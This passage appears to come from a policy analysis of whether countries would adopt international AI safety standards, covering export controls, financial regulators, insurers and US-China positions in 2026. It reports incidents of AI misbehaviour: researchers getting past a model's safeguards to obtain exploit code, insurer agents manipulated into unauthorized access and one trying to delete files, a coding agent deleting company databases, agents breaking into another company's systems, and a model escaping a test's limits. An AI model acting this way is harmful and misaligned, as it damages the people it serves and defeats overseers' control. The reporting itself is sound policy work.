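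Signing did not exempt a country from the chip controls. Commerce released its new rule the next day, requiring licences for Singapore and, as Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) adds, for the United Arab Emirates, except in deals involving only preapproved companies. Both governments had also signed the September call for control of frontier models. Israeli chip designers face new obstacles too, unless Washington has already approved them. Officials therefore seem to care more about where chips might end up than about what a government has signed. For a finance minister deciding whether to fund AI regulators, neither signature offers much evidence of a reward.

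Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning responded that China opposed "closed, exclusive groupings" in AI, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026). ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", the Trump administration's term for AI.) A state that imports technology from both the United States and China might see the declaration as a choice of supplier, and would then see an AI safety standard attached to it the same way.

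### Eighteen days without Fable 5

The United States can also cut off access to models, and did so in June 2026. On June 9, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards, to a small group of partners working on cyberdefence. Researchers at Amazon then got past some of Fable 5's safeguards and had it identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code to exploit one.

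On June 12 the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to provide either model to any foreign person, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The company trained a new filter that blocked the reported method more than 99% of the time but also refused more harmless coding requests. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 came back the next day.

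Anthropic argued that the method had revealed nothing dangerous, because every other model it tested, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could write the same exploit. Anthropic had an interest in that conclusion, though American government researchers agreed that its safeguards were very strong. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, doubts that outsiders can judge either side's claims, because the government had no standard process for evaluating them. Rasser also notes that lawyers disagree about whether letting a foreigner use a model on an American server counts as an export.

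Foreign governments could do nothing to keep their citizens' access. Users in Britain, which has one of the best-equipped AI safety institutes, lost Fable 5 at the same time as users in countries with no AI law. The order did concern safety, but the company, rather than any foreign government, had to satisfy it, through negotiations that Ramzanali and Lenhart describe as informal. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) reported that OpenAI also limited its GPT-5.6 model to a small group of approved customers that month after a government request.

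The episode is good evidence that Washington can cut off foreign access to a model overnight, but it offers little evidence that this power encourages other states to adopt standards. The table shows how the main conditions on access divide between companies and governments.

| Condition on access | Who has to meet it | Main concern |
|---|---|---|
| Testing and incident reports under the EU's AI Act | Developers | Harm from models |
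| Licence to serve foreigners, June 2026 | Anthropic | Misuse of models |
| Limits on chip sales to China, January 2026 | Sellers and buyers of chips | American supply and unauthorised use |
| Review of export controls, November 2026 | Five governments | Diversion of chips to China |

The first two conditions concern safety, but a government cannot meet them for its companies. The last depends on how effective a government's export controls are. A government that adopted a good AI safety standard would not gain access under any of the four conditions.

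The order also changed the product worldwide, because Anthropic applied the new filter to all users in response to one government's objection. This resembles the one-product effect that Bradford describes for EU rules, although Washington acted through an unpublished letter.

### Open-weight models as a substitute

Even if the United States and its allies made model access conditional on safety rules, states could turn to open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. The machine-learning researcher Sebastian Raschka estimated in December 2026 that open-weight models trailed the best closed models by about three months. By that estimate, a state that lost access to every closed model could download one roughly as capable as the best closed models of three months earlier, and no government could then switch off its copy.

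In the model of adoption, this lowers d, the fraction of value that a state loses by being shut out. The earlier example had d at 0.2, a cost of 10, a domestic benefit of 2, a reputational gain of 1 and foreign dealings worth 100. Let those dealings now be only the ones that involve AI models. If a free substitute cuts d to 0.05, the adoption threshold becomes

s* = (10 − 2 − 1) / (0.05 × 100) = 1.4

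No coalition is large enough to make adoption worthwhile, because 140% of the state's dealings would have to be with enforcing states. Even if every supplier of closed models took part, the state would lose 5 by staying out and a net 7 by adopting. The penalty would exceed the net cost of adopting only if d were above 0.07. Help with the costs would be more useful. If technical assistance cut the cost of adopting from 10 to 6, the required share of dealings would fall to 60%, which a group of large suppliers could reach.

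The value of 0.05 is invented, and the true figure varies by user. A three-month delay would hardly matter to an education ministry that wants a tutoring program, but it might matter a great deal to a central bank defending its payment system, since attackers could be using newer models. According to Anthropic, Mythos 5 finds and exploits software vulnerabilities better than any other model and all but the most skilled people. Anthropic gives it only to chosen partners and coordinates with the US government before adding more. Of everything a state gets from closed-model suppliers, early access to models like this for defence would be the hardest to replace.

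### What open weights do not replace

A downloaded model still needs chips to run. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up about 1,000 gigabytes. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so holding the model takes 13 of them, and serving a whole country takes many more. If a Brazilian ministry wanted to buy its own chips, the exporter would now need an American licence. Shipments to American companies in Brazil are exempt if the companies involved file monthly reports, which gives the ministry a reason to rent them from an American cloud provider and stay dependent on it.

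Chinese chips are an alternative, but in May 2025 the Commerce Department warned that using Huawei's Ascend chips anywhere could violate American export rules, according to Mondaq. A state could ignore the warning, but a bank or telephone company that needs other American technology might not take the risk.

Access to future models is uncertain too. A state keeps the copy it has downloaded, but the developer may not publish the next model, and after a year or two the old one could be far behind. States that use open weights to avoid American conditions therefore depend on developers continuing to publish their best models.

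Open weights also don't help a company that wants to sell AI in Europe, because a product built on a downloaded model still has to meet EU rules. For most importing states, then, chips remain a much stronger lever than models. With d at 0.2 and 90% of chip supply under American control, the state in the example would lose 18 by staying out and a net 7 by adopting, so it would adopt if Washington asked it to.

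### Competing with lax rules

Some states might do better by not adopting the standards and attracting business from states that do. United Nations University's *The AI Governance Arbitrage* warns that developers who find safety audits too burdensome may move to countries with fewer rules. It gives no example of a developer doing so, and a developer that moved would still have to follow the EU's rules if it wanted European customers.

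The danger is greater for rules that apply where the computing happens. A state might require data centres to identify their customers or report very large training runs, but customers could avoid this by renting chips in a neighbouring country. Suppose adopting such a rule costs the state in the example another 3 in lost investment. Its threshold then rises from 0.35 to 0.5 if d is 0.2, and from 1.4 to 2 if d is 0.05. An international standard would also need these rules most, because Trager's plan for verifying compliance relies partly on data from companies that supply computing power.

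Chinese companies' use of data centres in Malaysia shows that customers do cross borders to get around a rule, although the rule in that case was an export control. But a data centre needs power, land and a steady supply of new chips, and the United States responded by making the chips harder to get. A state that attracts customers by not vetting them could therefore be left without the computing capacity to serve them.

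## Would banks, investors and insurers reward adoption of AI standards?

If FATF's lists cost a country money, three features of international banking explain why. Banks treat FATF as a competent judge of a country's controls. A bank that deals with a badly supervised country may handle dirty money and be fined at home. Dollar payments pass through a limited number of correspondent banks, so if those banks are cautious about a country, it can't easily route payments around them. An AI safety standard would need similar conditions to spread through the financial system.

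### Who would judge a country's AI rules?

The Financial Stability Board (FSB) is one candidate. It replaced the Financial Stability Forum, one of the small clubs in Drezner's account, and coordinates financial authorities from 24 countries and jurisdictions. It also consults about 70 others through regional groups, according to an FSB press release (2026). Its decisions are not binding, but it conducts peer reviews. *FSB Chair Sets Out Work on AI & Stablecoins* (Basar, 2026) describes one of the reports the FSB sent to the G20 in October, which examined how governments fund temporary support for failing banks.

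By April 2026, the FSB was collecting its members' views on the risk of autonomous cyberattacks from Anthropic's Mythos model, according to Claims Journal's *Global Financial Watchdog to Share Insights on Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). In June it warned that banks could add to their problems by fixing software flaws too hastily, MLex's *Global financial watchdog raises concerns over frontier AI models* (2026) reported. The European Systemic Risk Board, which monitors threats to the EU's financial system, raised its assessment of cyber risk from "elevated" in March to "severe" in June, according to MFSA's *Frontier AI Models Could Strain Cyber Resilience in the Financial System* (2026).

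On August 31, Andrew Bailey, chair of the FSB and governor of the Bank of England, wrote to the G20's finance ministers and central bank governors. He told them that many jurisdictions had no protocols for managing how developers build, release and deploy frontier models, which increased the risks "for the financial sector and beyond" (quoted in Hindustan Times, *G20 Warned Of Growing Threat to Financial Stability*). The letter also called for safe model release "on a global basis", according to Seers (2026), in *AI cyber risk now top concern for global financial system, warns FSB*.

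Here a financial authority was commenting on how states regulate AI developers, as well as on how banks protect themselves. But the published extracts don't name any country that lacks protocols or give criteria for assessing countries. The FSB said only that it was considering what it could do within its mandate. A lender that wanted to charge such countries more would have had to identify them itself.

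The World Internet Conference's assessment grades individual countries, but lenders have had little time to learn whether low grades predict losses.

### What the FSB asks of banks

On October 15, 2026, the FSB published 12 "sound practices" for financial institutions that use AI. Four cover how a firm governs AI as a whole, including the board's responsibility for it. The other eight cover individual systems, including model choice, testing, human oversight and dependence on outside suppliers. DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026) describes one of the case studies, in which a large life insurer found during testing that people could manipulate its AI agents into trying to access systems without permission, and one agent tried to delete data files.

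After consulting on a draft, the FSB now advises firms to decide in advance when an agent must ask a person for approval, according to CNA's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI*. The FSB also dropped a suggestion that firms treat AI as "synthetic employees", because agents don't reason like people and may interpret a goal in unexpected ways.

The practices in the Financial Stability Board's (FSB) draft *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) are voluntary, and the draft stated that they were not meant to establish an international standard. They may still spread. In *The FSB's Sound Practices for Responsible AI Adoption* (2026), the law firm Skadden expects them to influence supervisors and advises financial firms to compare their own rules with them. A central bank outside the FSB could copy them with little effort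 and would get safer banks, which is a good reason to adopt them even if no one abroad notices.

But the practices cover how banks use AI, not how governments regulate the companies that develop it. A country could make all 12 compulsory for its banks and still let a developer release a frontier model without any testing. Knowing that a country had adopted them would therefore inform investors about its banks but not about its rules for developers.

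### The industry's case against a global rulebook

Many financial firms don't want a global standard. The Global City's *AI in financial services* (2026), a report from a body that promotes London as a financial centre, argues that AI mostly enlarges risks that banks already manage. An AI system that decides on loans already has to follow the rules on lending, testing models and protecting data. New rules would duplicate these and might be out of date by the time they were published. The report therefore recommends shared definitions and indicators, which national regulators would apply through existing laws.

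It also criticizes the EU's AI Act for adding a layer of rules to a firm's whole business, because running a different version of an AI system in each country is impractical, which is how firms experience the Brussels effect.

The argument is persuasive for a bank's own use of AI, since a regulator who can already punish a bank for unfair lending doesn't need a separate rule for unfair lending by software. It is much weaker for the danger in Bailey's letter, because rules on lending or model testing apply to the bank and can't make a foreign developer test a model that criminals might use to attack the bank. The report also dates from January 2026, before the FSB and the European Systemic Risk Board issued their warnings about frontier models.

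### Avoiding a country doesn't avoid the risk

A correspondent bank that closes an account in a badly supervised country no longer risks a fine for the payments that went through that account. Closing it serves both the bank's own interest and the aim of the standard, so nobody has to order the bank to leave.

Lenders cannot protect themselves from AI risks in this way. Suppose a developer in a country with weak rules releases a model that is very good at breaking into banks. A German bank that had refused to lend to that country would be just as exposed to attack as one that had lent to it, because the attacker could be anywhere. Bailey wrote in the August letter that differences between countries' laws and defences could have consequences far beyond the country where an incident began. Governments therefore have a strong reason to want a common standard, but an individual bank has no reason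 to penalise a country that lacks one.

Regulators could give banks a reason to reward adoption. If American or European supervisors made banks hold more capital against loans to countries with poor AI rules, the banks would charge those countries more. They would be responding to a rule, much as correspondent banks already do when they assess a foreign bank's home supervision under American law. The FSB's practices contain no such requirement.

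Banks also use country lists partly because they have too many foreign customers to investigate each one thoroughly. There are far fewer frontier AI developers. An investor with billions of dollars in one can read its safety reports and question its managers, and would learn little more from a grade for its home country.

### Could cloud providers act like correspondent banks?

A few very large cloud providers dominate the business of renting out computing power. They resemble correspondent banks in some respects, because they are few, know who pays them and can cut a customer off. Banks also depend on cloud providers. In October 2025 the FSB examined how authorities could monitor finance's reliance on a small number of outside providers, according to Regulation Tomorrow (2025).

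That report treats concentration as a weakness, but market enforcement depends on it, because a country can ignore one cautious bank if a hundred others will serve it. Financial regulators want firms to be able to keep operating if a large provider fails. If banks and other customers spread their work over more providers, the system becomes safer but each provider has less power to enforce a standard.

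Cloud providers also have less reason than banks to turn customers away. A customer from a country with no AI law pays as much as any other, and Amazon, Google and Microsoft have invested heavily in AI developers that are also their customers. American chip controls require data-centre operators to check where some customers come from, but not whether a customer's government requires safety tests.

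Even a legal duty to ask would affect few governments directly if it applied only to customers who train frontier models, because most countries would have no company it covered. Extending the duty to every customer that runs a model would reach almost every country, but the provider would then have to check hospitals and shops that pose little danger.

### Insurers are excluding AI

Insurers have changed their contracts more visibly than banks have. Most American insurers use standard wording from the Insurance Services Office, a unit of the data company Verisk that is unrelated to the international standards body ISO. In January 2026 the office issued forms that let insurers exclude generative AI from general liability policies, which cover a business when it injures someone, damages property or defames a competitor. Insurers can choose how much to exclude, according to aicentral's *The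 coverage gap*. One form removes cover for physical harm, defamation and similar claims, while another removes it only for defamation and similar claims.

AIG, Great American and WR Berkley each asked state regulators for permission to exclude AI claims from corporate liability policies. Berkley's proposed exclusion covered "any actual or alleged use" of AI, while AIG said it had no immediate plans to use its exclusion. Lucas (2026) reports in *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI* that by November exclusions were spreading in both general and professional liability policies.

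Insurers fear many claims at once more than a single large one. If an insurer covers 10,000 businesses, each with a 1% chance per year of an AI failure that costs $1 million, it expects to pay $100 million a year. If the failures are independent, it will rarely pay more than $130 million. But if all the businesses use the same model and it fails for all of them at once, the insurer pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $10 billion in the other. The average is the same, but the insurer would need far more capital to survive the bad year. According to aicentral, Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon told the Financial Times that the industry could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million at one company, but not thousands of linked claims.

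Leading cyber insurers, by contrast, now state that their policies cover AI. Infosecurity Magazine's *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* (2026) warns that a policy with a $5 million limit might pay only $500,000 for an AI claim, and may not cover a company's own mistakes. In April 2026, a coding agent at PocketOS Software used valid credentials to delete the company's databases in nine seconds. A policy written for break-ins might not cover such a loss.

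John Doyle, chief executive of the insurance broker Marsh, said in October that broad AI exclusions could cause "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*). Marsh earns money by arranging cover, so it has an interest in keeping cover available, but the contradictory policies support Doyle's point.

### Do the exclusions put pressure on governments?

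National Law Review's *The AI Exclusion Wave* explains that the standard American exclusion forms apply based on whether generative AI caused a loss and what kind of loss it was. The law in the developer's home country makes no difference. Even if South Korea enforced its AI law perfectly, a Korean company's American subsidiary with one of these exclusions would still have no cover for those losses, so the government would have gained nothing from insurers by regulating well.

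Insurers can also put conditions on cover instead of refusing it. National Law Review's *The New AI Coverage Fight* mentions questions to applicants, lower limits and special terms for AI. Requiring regular testing, for example, could make a company more careful, and the insurer would have reason to check because it would pay for a failure. aicentral even suggests that insurers could regulate AI faster than any government. But an insurer that excludes AI entirely has little reason to inspect anyone, because it owes nothing after an accident. Even well-designed conditions tie the price of cover to the company's own conduct, so the company's government would benefit only if insurers accepted national supervision in place of their own checks.

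Banks, investors and insurers might reward adoption if the government produced information they lacked. Insurers have few past losses from which to estimate the cost of AI failures, and a compulsory national register of incidents would help them. For a similar reason, lenders seem to have rewarded governments for publishing economic statistics. But figures on a widely used model's failures in one country would help insurers set prices in every country, so governments that didn't collect them would share the reward.

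### Credit ratings and data-centre loans

Using sovereign credit ratings to reward adoption of AI standards would avoid the need to build trust in a new assessor, because investors already use these ratings. But a rating measures how likely a government is to repay its debts, so adopting a standard would affect the rating only if it noticeably changed that likelihood.

Suppose, generously, that adopting a standard cut a government's chance of default by 0.01 percentage points a year, and that lenders lose 60% of their money in a default. Lenders could then accept an interest rate 0.006 percentage points lower, saving the government $60,000 a year on a $1 billion bond. In the earlier example, the IMF's data standard was worth about $6 million on the same bond, a hundred times as much. Strong cyber defences might matter more to a rating, because an attack on a country's tax or payment system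 could be very expensive, but a government can build them without regulating AI developers.

Loans to data centres depend more directly on AI. The lender expects to be repaid from the rent, so it has to consider whether the tenants will keep paying and whether the site will have enough power and chips. National rules matter to the lender if they could interrupt the rent, as American export controls clearly could. A safety standard that let regulators halt a dangerous training run could also interrupt it, so a lender might prefer a country without such a standard.

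However, a government without a settled procedure can also stop an AI business overnight, as the order that led Anthropic to shut off Fable 5 showed. A lender may therefore find a known rule less worrying than an emergency order. Which risk matters more probably depends on the tenant, since rules on frontier training would barely affect a data centre that serves hospitals and shops. In either case the lender is protecting its loan, so it would reward a government for predictable rules, whether strict or lax.

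### Buying AI from abroad

Banks may have more reason to consider a country's AI regulation when they buy AI than when they lend. The FSB's last sound practice is for them to manage the risks of outside AI suppliers, which include many small companies as well as the frontier developers. In some countries, for instance, smaller financial institutions work with AI companies to develop credit-scoring tools.

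A Kenyan company might offer such a tool to a bank in Portugal. If the contract were worth $30,000 to the bank but checking the supplier cost $40,000, the bank would decline. If it could rely on Kenyan regulators' tests against a standard it recognised, its own checks might cost $10,000 and it would buy the tool. The company would therefore have a reason to ask its government to adopt the standard, as exporters do in the California effect. However, the standard would cover credit scoring, not frontier models, and the bank would still need someone it trusted to confirm that the regulators had tested the tool properly.

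## Would the United States and China adopt?

A standard on how developers build and test frontier models has most of its effect in the countries where those developers work. NDTV's *How China Is Tackling The Threat Of AI Escaping Human Control* calls the United States and China the two major driving forces of frontier AI. If all governments except these two required tests before release, the requirement would cover the leading models only when developers released them in those other countries.

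These two countries are also the hardest to pressure into adopting. In the model of adoption, a state with little foreign business relative to its economy has a high threshold for adopting, and exports are only about a tenth of GDP in the United States and a fifth in China. Both can also retaliate, which the model leaves out. A government that shuts out American AI might lose access to American chips, so fewer governments will dare to enforce a standard against the United States than against Kenya.

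### How they have treated other standards

The table compares the two countries' records on four financial and tax standards. American officials helped to write all four.

| Standard | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Final Basel III capital rules (2017) | Proposed in 2023, not final by the end of 2025 | In force since January 2024 |
| FATF's rule on company ownership | Reporting began in January 2024, but domestic companies have been exempt since March 2025 | Reporting began in November 2024 |
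| OECD standard for exchanging data on bank accounts (2014) | Never joined | Exchanging data since 2018 |
| 15% minimum tax on large multinationals (2021) | Withdrew in January 2025, and won an exemption for its companies in January 2026 | Agreed in 2021, no national law by the end of 2025 |

American regulators' first proposal for the final Basel III rules would have raised the affected banks' capital requirements by about 16%. The banks campaigned against it, and in September 2024 the Federal Reserve outlined a version with roughly half the increase for the largest banks. At the end of 2025, new leaders at the agencies were preparing another version. Britain meanwhile postponed its own rules to 2027, citing uncertainty about the American timetable, which suggests that delay in a large market can lead other countries to delay too.

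The United States adopted FATF's standard on company ownership and then retreated from it. FATF's assessors gave the country the lowest rating for effectiveness in this area in 2016, and Congress passed an ownership disclosure law in 2021. In March 2025 the Treasury exempted domestic companies, which made up nearly all of the roughly 32 million companies the law covered. FATF has never put the United States on its lists.

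Bank account data is different because the United States already gets the data it wants. Under a 2010 American law, foreign banks must report their American clients or lose 30% of certain payments from the United States. The OECD standard applies a similar reporting requirement across more than 100 jurisdictions. The United States would gain little by joining and would have to send more information abroad.

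China's record looks better on paper. It passed its first general law against money laundering in 2006 and joined FATF in June 2007. That November, the Federal Reserve considered China's progress on money laundering before allowing China Merchants Bank to open a branch in New York, so access to foreign markets was probably one reason China adopted the rules. But in 2019 FATF's assessors gave China, too, the lowest rating for effectiveness on company ownership. China has also adopted most of these rules as a member of the bodies that set them. The Basel Committee reviewed China's capital rules in 2013, four years after China joined, and found them compliant overall, although such reviews cover only the written rules and not how they are applied.

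These four cases make the United States look more resistant than it is, because they include the best-known departures and omit standards it follows with little dispute, such as most of ICAO's. They still show that a large state can help write a standard and then abandon it once compliance becomes more burdensome at home.

### Where Washington stands

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, whose AI business includes xAI. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, companies that train and deploy frontier models should have

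- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment, and stop it from hacking other systems;
- an internal team that checks whether the controls work;
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator that does the same;
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and ensures that the company fixes problems.

The accord creates no legal duty. Trump called it morally binding, though the text allows for later laws. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarizes the terms as an instruction to press ahead, sound optimistic and "police yourselves".

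On December 3, the companies agreed to form the internal team and hire the auditor by December 31, according to The Standard's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. They are to have minimum standards for their internal controls by January 31, 2027, and aim to hold the board committee's first meeting by the same date.

An outside audit is more than most governments have obtained from these companies. But Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord doesn't name a common auditor or a single testing method. Two auditors could therefore approve very different safeguards. The companies have promised to meet regularly to develop standards, and those meetings could bring an international testing method into American practice without the government adopting anything.

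Since September, Trump has expressed both openness to AI guardrails and opposition to regulation. In a CBS interview, reported in The Indian Express' *US President Donald Trump says AI risks can be managed*, he said "I don't mind guardrails" but did not want rules that would put the United States in "a deep second position" behind China. On November 19, at a summit of Asian and Pacific leaders in Shenzhen, he opposed regulation that would "stifle" AI. News agencies disagree about an important word in his remarks. Bloomberg reported that he opposed any form of "robust" regulation, in Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry* (2026). AFP and Yonhap reported the word as "globalist", in Hürriyet Daily News' *‘US opposes globalist regulation of AI’* (2026) and Korea JoongAng Daily's *Trump hails ‘super intelligence’ while calls for caution at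 APEC summit*, respectively.

The word was more likely "globalist" than "robust," because two agencies heard "globalist." Rejecting "globalist" rules would leave room for strict American ones, while rejecting "robust" rules would exclude both American and international ones.

The administration's diplomacy fits "globalist" well. A White House official said Washington would press G20 members not to create new AI oversight bodies before their December summit in Miami (Stan, 2026, *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything to govern AI*). At a G20 meeting in North Carolina, the president's technology adviser, Michael Kratsios, promoted the "Carolina Principles", whose signatories agree not to write entirely new regulations for AI. Kratsios told reporters that China had signed, but he did not provide the document (The Indian Express, *US urges G20 to adopt lighter AI regulation*).

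### Where Beijing stands

If China did sign the Carolina Principles, they haven't restrained it much. On November 3, Wang Ruomeng, an official at China's economic planning agency, said that the agency was speeding up AI legislation. *Trung Quốc dự định ban hành bộ tiêu chuẩn về quản lý AI*, published by Báo Mới, reports that the plans include safety standards for models from development to use. Wang said that developers must disclose safety risks, incidents and vulnerabilities. The agency also promised transition periods and room for experiments, and China will keep encouraging open models. No text of the law has appeared yet, so it is unclear whether it will require tests before release.

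Chinese officials have written about losing control of AI for longer than many Americans realise. NDTV traces the idea to a safety framework of September 2024, which did not rule out that future AI might obtain resources, copy itself and seek power. The framework's third version, released in September 2026, warned of a self-accelerating trend that could exceed human control, according to The Korea Times' *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (2026).

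An essay in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, went further in November. In *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* ("How to respond to the practical challenges of global AI governance"), 青原 (2026) wrote that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that in an intelligence explosion AI might develop goals that differ from what people expect and even threaten human survival. In *Trump on superintelligence*, jacquesthibs (2026) reports that Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet. jacquesthibs also notes that the essay doesn't call for slowing down, and that some readers may take it as the journal's own view rather than a change of policy.

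The essay also indicates which standards China would refuse. 青原 accuses unnamed countries of bypassing the United Nations to form small clubs that exclude the Global South. A follow-up, 求是网's *携手构建公正合理的全球人工智能治理体系* (2026), rejects any single regulatory template and defends each state's right to choose its own model. It also supports aligning technical standards and setting safety limits that nobody may cross, with a large role for the UN and the World AI Cooperation Organization, founded in Shanghai in 2026.

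China would therefore probably reject a finished text from a Western club, even a good one. It did join FATF in 2007, although others had written the rules, but it needed foreign financial markets then more than it needs foreign approval of its AI rules today.

### If trading partners adopted first

One argument for optimism about US adoption relies on the California effect. If enough large markets imposed safety rules, American developers would have to meet them anyway, and might then ask for a similar law at home to bind rivals that have not been meeting them.

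The EU's code and the state laws in California and New York were a start, and some companies want the federal government to go further. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slowing frontier development so that safety measures could catch up, and Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman publicly agreed, according to WSVN's *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*. Anton Leicht explains in *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* (Leicht and Singer, 2026) that the companies need government because only a law can bind a developer that refuses to join the others.

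The minimum tax is the closest precedent, and it weakens this argument. The EU, Britain, Japan and others adopted the tax first. To deal with holdouts, the rules let adopting countries collect the missing tax from a multinational if its home country did not. Congress then considered a retaliatory tax on investors from those countries. The G7 agreed to exempt American companies, Congress dropped the retaliatory tax, and more than 140 countries accepted the exemption in January 2026. Many countries still collect the tax from other companies, so IPS Journal goes too far in saying the whole effort "unravelled" after the American withdrawal, but the enforcing countries did give way to the country with the largest market.

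AI safety rules might fare better because the companies are divided. American multinationals had good reason to welcome a tax exemption, while some AI developers want rules that bind their competitors. But the adopting countries depend on American chips and models, which gives Washington more leverage over them than it had in the tax dispute.

The argument is even weaker for China. Alibaba and DeepSeek did not join the EU's code, and a foreign regulator could keep out a Chinese open-weight model only by pursuing every company that uses it.

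### Fear of accidents at home

A government that fears its own country's AI has reason to adopt safety standards even without pressure from foreign customers. In the model, accidents raise B, the domestic benefit of adopting, much as the Asian financial crisis raised it for China and turned the country's leaders towards Basel I.

Accidents at American AI companies have already changed US policy a little. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July, Anthropic and Meta disclosed incidents of their own. The accord's clause on hacking followed within months. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wants developers to be liable for such attacks, according to *US, China to meet again on AI safety in two months*.

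China has had fewer warnings of this kind. The Korea Times reports that Huawei's rotating chairman, Eric Xu, wondered whether Chinese AI was advanced enough to face the risks Americans were debating, and suggested that developers might need to speed up to "feel the risks". NDTV reports that Kimi K3, from the Chinese developer Moonshot, got past the limits of a test at Britain's AI Security Institute. Beijing could dismiss an escape in a foreign laboratory more easily than an attack by a Chinese AI agent on a Chinese hospital. Scott Singer thinks China's position may well change as its companies see evidence of catastrophic risk in their own models.

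Fear of accidents is a better reason for domestic rules than for international ones. China and the United States could each require developers to report incidents to their own government, each using its own definition of an incident. A shared standard is useful mainly when an accident in one country can hurt the other. Each government then wants the other to be careful, and may have to accept the same rule in exchange.

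### The fear of falling behind

When asked in September whether the industry should slow down, Trump gave the main reason for refusing that exchange, saying "whoever wins AI wins". CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reported that after meeting China's president, Xi Jinping, that month, Trump said the United States would not be "putting on brakes" and claimed a lead of at least a year. Chinese officials have similar suspicions. The foreign ministry dismissed Amodei's call as "fearmongering", a response Singer attributes partly to fierce opposition to American containment.

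Shlomit Wagman, who once chaired FATF's group on risk, argues in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (2026) that restraint is rational for each side only if it is confident enough that the other is restrained too. Wagman therefore proposes that the two governments agree in advance on warning signs, such as AI doing a rapidly growing share of AI research, and on steps to slow or pause when those signs appear.

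A little algebra shows what "confident enough" means. Suppose a country gains G from restraint if its rival is also restrained, and loses L if the rival is not, compared in each case with racing on. If p is the chance that the rival is restrained, restraint pays when

pG > (1 − p)L, or p > L / (G + L)

With G at 3 and L at 9, a government would have to be more than 75% sure that its rival would do the same. Those values might describe a long pause in training. If the standard is instead a safety test that delays release by two weeks, the government would lose much less if its rival skipped it. With L at 1, it needs to be only 25% sure. The racing argument is therefore strong against a pause but rather weak against testing, auditing and incident reports, which are most of what AI safety standards cover.

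Wagman's plan could also fail because it assumes that G is positive, meaning that each country prefers joint restraint to racing against a rival that has stopped. A government that cares mostly about winning would want to keep racing even if it could verify that its rival had stopped, and Trump's remarks suggest this attitude. Only a penalty for racing or a greater fear of the technology, not inspectors, could solve this problem.

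Some restraints pay even if the rival ignores them. In Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn’t*, Muhammad Amir gives two examples: keeping a person in charge of lethal force, and crisis communication between major powers. A military whose systems can escalate without permission endangers itself first. (The second example fits less well, because a hotline is no use if nobody answers.)

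The two governments agreed in September to set up a channel for AI incidents. In November, according to Bessent, Trump and Xi agreed that people should always take part in military decisions that use AI. Bessent said this had "nothing to do with competition" (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). Trump also spoke of "joint guardrails", but China's record of the meeting adds little detail, jacquesthibs notes. Neither agreement sets a test for frontier models.

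### Would Chinese developers slow down if American ones did?

ChinaTalk argues that China is less likely to carry on and take the lead than many people assume, because Chinese developers depend on American progress. They train on the outputs of American models, a practice called distillation, and they copy methods and buy training materials that American developers have already paid to prove.

The top American developers have about 16 times as much computing power as their Chinese counterparts. Based on past trends, this should give them a lead of about 13 months, but the research group Epoch AI finds an average gap of about seven. The difference of about six months is roughly what Chinese developers gain by following the American ones. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, separately estimates that they gain about 6.5 months from distillation alone.

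By a rough calculation, the United States would lose part of its lead, but not all of it, if its developers gave up half their computing power. Their sixteenfold advantage in computing power is four doublings and is worth 13 months, so each doubling is worth about 3.25 months. Giving up half would reduce the lead from computing power to 9.75 months. If following American developers still saved China 6.5 months, the actual lead would be 3.25 months. If following always recovered half of the lead from computing power, the actual lead would be almost five months.

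Holding finished models back for longer tests would disadvantage the United States even less, because Chinese developers would have to wait longer to copy them. ChinaTalk expects such delays to preserve the true gap between the two countries, and perhaps widen it.

The result depends heavily on the size of the gap. In December, Sebastian Raschka estimated the gap for open-weight models at three months, which a loss of 3.25 months would erase. But American developers also hold unreleased models, which add about two months to their lead according to ChinaTalk, so that lead is probably safer than Raschka's figure suggests.

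But Chinese developers would not be adopting a standard if they fell behind because they had less to copy. They would still be going as fast as they could, and the prospect of catching up might make Beijing less willing to restrain them. Some do not want to slow down. Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", according to jacquesthibs. The analysis therefore does more to remove an American excuse for not regulating than to give China a reason to regulate.

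### Which premises can be tested?

Chinese regulators have published three versions of an AI safety framework, and NDTV reports that they have begun turning its principles into more specific rules for AI agents. Trump's claim to CBS that China had no restrictions like those under discussion in the United States is therefore doubtful, though it is fair to ask how strictly officials enforce the Chinese rules.

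Events in 2027 should help test the claim that Chinese developers depend on following American ones. American developers now hide their models' full reasoning, and Anthropic says early evidence suggests that its defences have cut the data that copiers harvest by 90–99%. The United States has also restricted Chinese companies' access to rented chips abroad. If these channels matter as much as ChinaTalk believes, the gap should widen towards 13 months. Because both changes came at about the same time, a wider gap would not show which one caused it.

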